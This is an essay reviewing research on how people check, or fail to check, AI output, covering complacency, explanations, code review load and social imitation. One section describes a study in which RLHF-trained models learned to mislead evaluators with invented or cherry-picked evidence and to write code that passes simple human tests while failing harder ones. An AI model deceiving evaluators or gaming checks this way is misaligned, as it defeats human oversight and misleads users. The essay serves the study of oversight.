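*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine too loosely to notice when it fails. In a typical experiment, people steer a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines, and they have to step in when the system misses a fault. They overlook more of these faults when the system's reliability has been constant than when it has alternated between high and low. This happens mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts are also susceptible, and practice alone doesn't eliminate the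 problem.

Some chatbot users also stopped checking as they came to trust the tool, according to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026). The survey asked 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 whether they check AI output, and why. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 24% said rarely or never. One wrote, "I hardly ever check the results from Ai because it's usually pretty accurate." That may be sound judgement or verification bias.

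People may also check less than they say they do. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people followed an AI system's links to its sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

People can accept an AI's mistakes even when it is often wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and many people say that 100 machines would take 100 minutes to make 100 widgets, when the answer is 5 minutes. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be wrong about half the time. Compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Orland reports in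 *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They found it was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on tests of abstract reasoning.

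Shaw and Nave don't regard surrender as irrational in itself, since an AI that is more accurate than its user could well give better results. Their figures partly support this. If the chatbot is right half the time, a gain of 25 points when it is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong average out to a gain of 5, so people did slightly better with it than without it. They could have done better still by checking, because puzzles like the one about widgets don't take long to work through.

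### When checking takes effort

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Many experiments have found that explanations don't reduce it, and some that they make it worse. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five online studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes.

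Each maze had four exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, while people working alone in a pilot study were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

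In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn route made no difference to overreliance. People could solve these mazes at a glance, so the explanation saved them little effort. The route also had no effect in mazes of 25 by 25 squares, though the researchers had expected one. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 by 50, because tracing the route took much less effort than searching the maze.

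When the AI gave the same information as a list of steps ("left, up, right, up"), people had to match each word to the maze. They overrelied more than people who saw a drawn route, and about as much as people who got no explanation. Another version turned the route blue wherever it continued past a wall. Overreliance fell to zero with that version, though only 15 people saw it.

People also seem to value an explanation more when it saves them more work. In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one, and about 17 more in a medium maze than in an easy one.

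Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Lijo's formula describes the same trade-off, though these experiments don't show that people weigh it correctly. The explanations were also unusually good, because anyone who checked them could always see the AI's mistake, and a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer is right.

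Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this last property is what matters. In their view, an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research and ask whether people with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Number of tests | People and AI together did better than either alone |
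|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, all unclear |

The three cases are unclear because people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Someone who didn't know them might have sorted a few of the tests differently.

If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters less for decisions than many researchers assume. Suppose a doctor reads a faithful explanation showing that a model based its diagnosis mainly on the patient's age and blood pressure. The doctor knows how the model reached its answer, but not whether the patient has the disease. A test result that settles the diagnosis would be more useful, even if the model hadn't used it.

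Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases, and they accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a model. An auditor has a different problem, because the explanation is itself the claim to check. The auditor needs a way to check it, as the drawn route let people check the exit. One option is an experiment on the model that would come out differently if the explanation were false.

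Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer or explanation, for example by making them wait. Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures, known as cognitive forcing, in a 2021 study described by Vasconcelos and colleagues. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to adopt those designs.

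Left to themselves, people often choose quick checks. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts by researchers, most of them at American universities, who each described one occasion when they used AI to help with programming. The accounts date from summer 2025:

| How they judged the result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
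| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph it produced | 16.2% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

Running a program shows whether it crashes, but a program can leave out half the data and still run. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to which checks they described. Those who trusted the tool more, or felt more able to do the work without it, tended to trust their checks more. More experienced programmers checked in much the same ways as less experienced ones. The researchers were recalling a single episode in a few sentences, so they may have left out some of what they did, but it seems unlikely that many ran thorough tests and forgot to say so.

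### Little to lose

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the reward as well as the effort of checking. In one study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was higher. The drawn route reduced overreliance in this study too, so better pay and easier checking each seem to help.

People give similar reasons in everyday life. Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey didn't check because they used AI only for entertainment or for things that didn't matter to them. Others checked because a mistake could reach a client or make them look stupid in front of colleagues. Both groups were thinking about how a mistake would affect them. The survey provides little evidence about whether people check as carefully when a mistake would harm somebody else, and the maze study didn't test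 this, since each person's mistakes affected only their own bonus.

Higher stakes don't completely solve the problem. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This made them more critical of the chatbot, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Paying people can get them to look for a mistake, but it doesn't help much if they then find the AI's reasoning convincing.

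### More work than reviewers can read

Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they don't check because they use AI to save time. The pressure to skip checking is stronger when AI also increases the amount of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

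He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, each developer was completing about twice as many as before, and the company attributed roughly 90% of them to AI. The total had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
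|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1× | 2× |

People were doing at least as much checking as before, although these percentages make it look like less. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and because there were more reviewers, the total number with comments rose by roughly two thirds. The extra work went into silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without writing anything, and these about doubled per reviewer. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because both the total number of pull requests and the unreviewed share grew.

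Reviewers don't seem to have given AI's work less scrutiny than their colleagues'. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI's were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also drew slightly more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. The decline in review therefore seems to result more from volume than from special trust in AI, although the labels weren't random and the labelled changes may have been safer.

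The missing reviews do not appear to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the company had been reviewing more than it needed to. But developers reverse a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, and these measures miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain later. The company's records also don't show whether reviewers let more changes through because the code was reliable or because checking it took too long.

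The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much of it developers could use. Its experience doesn't show what would happen if a hospital or a bank tripled its volume of work in the same way. In the laboratory, Shaw and Nave found that time pressure made people less accurate. A correct chatbot made up for part of that loss, but a wrong one still lowered accuracy. Someone in a hurry may therefore have good reason to use AI but have trouble catching its mistakes.

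### Explanations that persuade

Some people decide whether to check an output by how it looks. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they check when a result seems suspicious or contradicts what they know. This catches obvious mistakes but misses ones that look plausible. Training could make mistakes harder to spot, because most assistants go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, including answers with errors they missed.

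In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by training small models on two tasks and having people evaluate the models' answers from before and after training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, while the model argued for one. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Correct evaluations earned more money.

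For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. After training, evaluators approved more answers, although the answers were hardly any more accurate:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
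|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss after the models were trained. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the first reading reward and 18.3 for programming.

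The programming task shows how a model could learn to get past a particular kind of check. In a pilot study, people tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple examples. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the tests people tended to write but failed harder cases, and the programs became less readable.

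However, these results may not hold up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim, though they say that one rerun isn't comprehensive counter-evidence. It seems best to treat the size of the effect as unknown. There is still reason to expect some effect, because people can't penalise errors they don't notice.

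A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), gives partial support. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, well above the level before training. In a set of shopping conversations, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true statements that create a false impression. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, but these results don't show that the misleading language raised the ratings or that readers accepted more wrong answers.

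A fluent explanation may also lead people to look at less of the evidence. Warren and colleagues had 208 people judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. The system was wrong about half of them. Everyone could open two documents that it had used, and the researchers divided people into three groups:

| What people saw with the verdict | Opened both documents for every claim | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
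|---|---|---|
| A certainty score only | 83% | 35.5% |
| An explanation of the verdict | 57% | 39.5% |
| An explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 55% | 32.1% |

People who got a written explanation opened less of the evidence, but they weren't significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict. The explanations summarised the documents, so people may have learned enough from them to do without the originals. Some participants also spotted faulty logic in the explanations. Those who trusted the system less tended to rely more on the documents.

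Far more people looked at the evidence here than in the studies with links, probably because the documents were in the same window and opened with one click. The result suggests that convenient evidence can partly counter the influence of a fluent explanation. But people could reject a verdict by choosing "do more research" without having to do any. If they'd had to do the research, they might have accepted more of the wrong verdicts. They also didn't always judge the evidence well. The documents didn't name their sources, and some people put more trust in the ones with statistics just because they contained numbers.

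### Colleagues who don't check

People who see their colleagues accept AI output unchecked may start to do the same. No experiment described here tests this, and He and colleagues' records don't show whether reviewers copied one another's silent approvals. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) studied the idea in a computer simulation. A simulation can show what follows from assumptions about people, but it is not evidence that they behave that way.

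The simulation has 400 artificial users who face a series of tasks. On each task, a user can work alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the AI and verify its answer. Users learn the truth about an answer only when they verify it. When they don't, they tend to think it was better than it was. Biswas then makes unchecked use more attractive when a user's neighbours do it:

appeal of accepting = τ − *c* + *s*π.

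Here τ is how good the user expects the AI's answer to be, *c* is the effort of using the AI, π is the share of neighbours who accepted an answer unchecked on the previous task, and *s* is how much their example matters. Users usually choose the option with the greatest appeal.

When the AI is poor and the tasks are hard, users verify 29% of the time at *s* = 0 but only 0.2% of the time at *s* = 0.6. The AI's quality and the users' ability stay the same, so the change comes entirely from imitation. Each user who stops checking makes stopping more appealing to their neighbours. The decline is gradual, which might make it harder to notice in a real organisation.

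When users simply learn from one another's experience, their opinions of the AI move closer together, but the average level of overreliance stays about the same unless influential users spread opinions that are already biased.

Biswas also tried three remedies in a population where *s* was 0.3 and users verified only 4% of the time. Letting users see when their neighbours verified raised the verification rate to nearly 100%. Weakening the influence of unchecked use raised it to 17%, and cutting the effort of checking to a quarter raised it to 12%. Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier.

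That ranking depends heavily on the numbers Biswas chose. Biswas set the strength of the good example from neighbours who verify at 1.0, more than three times that of the bad example it had to overcome, and weaker versions brought only a partial recovery. Biswas's sensitivity analysis found that, with a poor AI and hard tasks, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor it varied. The maze experiments, which involved real people, also found that easier checking helped. A company could still test the idea cheaply by showing which changes a colleague had examined closely and which had received only a silent approval.

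### Explanations without an answer key

Researchers need to count people's mistakes, so most of these tasks have known answers. A maze has one correct exit, and fact-checkers had already investigated the claims about windmills. Few if any experiments have tested how people judge a model's account of its own weights, where usually nobody knows the right answer.

The maze results give some reason for concern, because an account of a model's internals is more like the written list of steps than the drawn route. A mistake in it is harder to spot than a drawn line crossing a wall. On the other hand, people might be more suspicious of claims about something they can't see. To find out, researchers could plant habits in models and give auditors a mix of true and false accounts of those habits. They could vary how long each account takes to check and count how many false ones the auditors accept.
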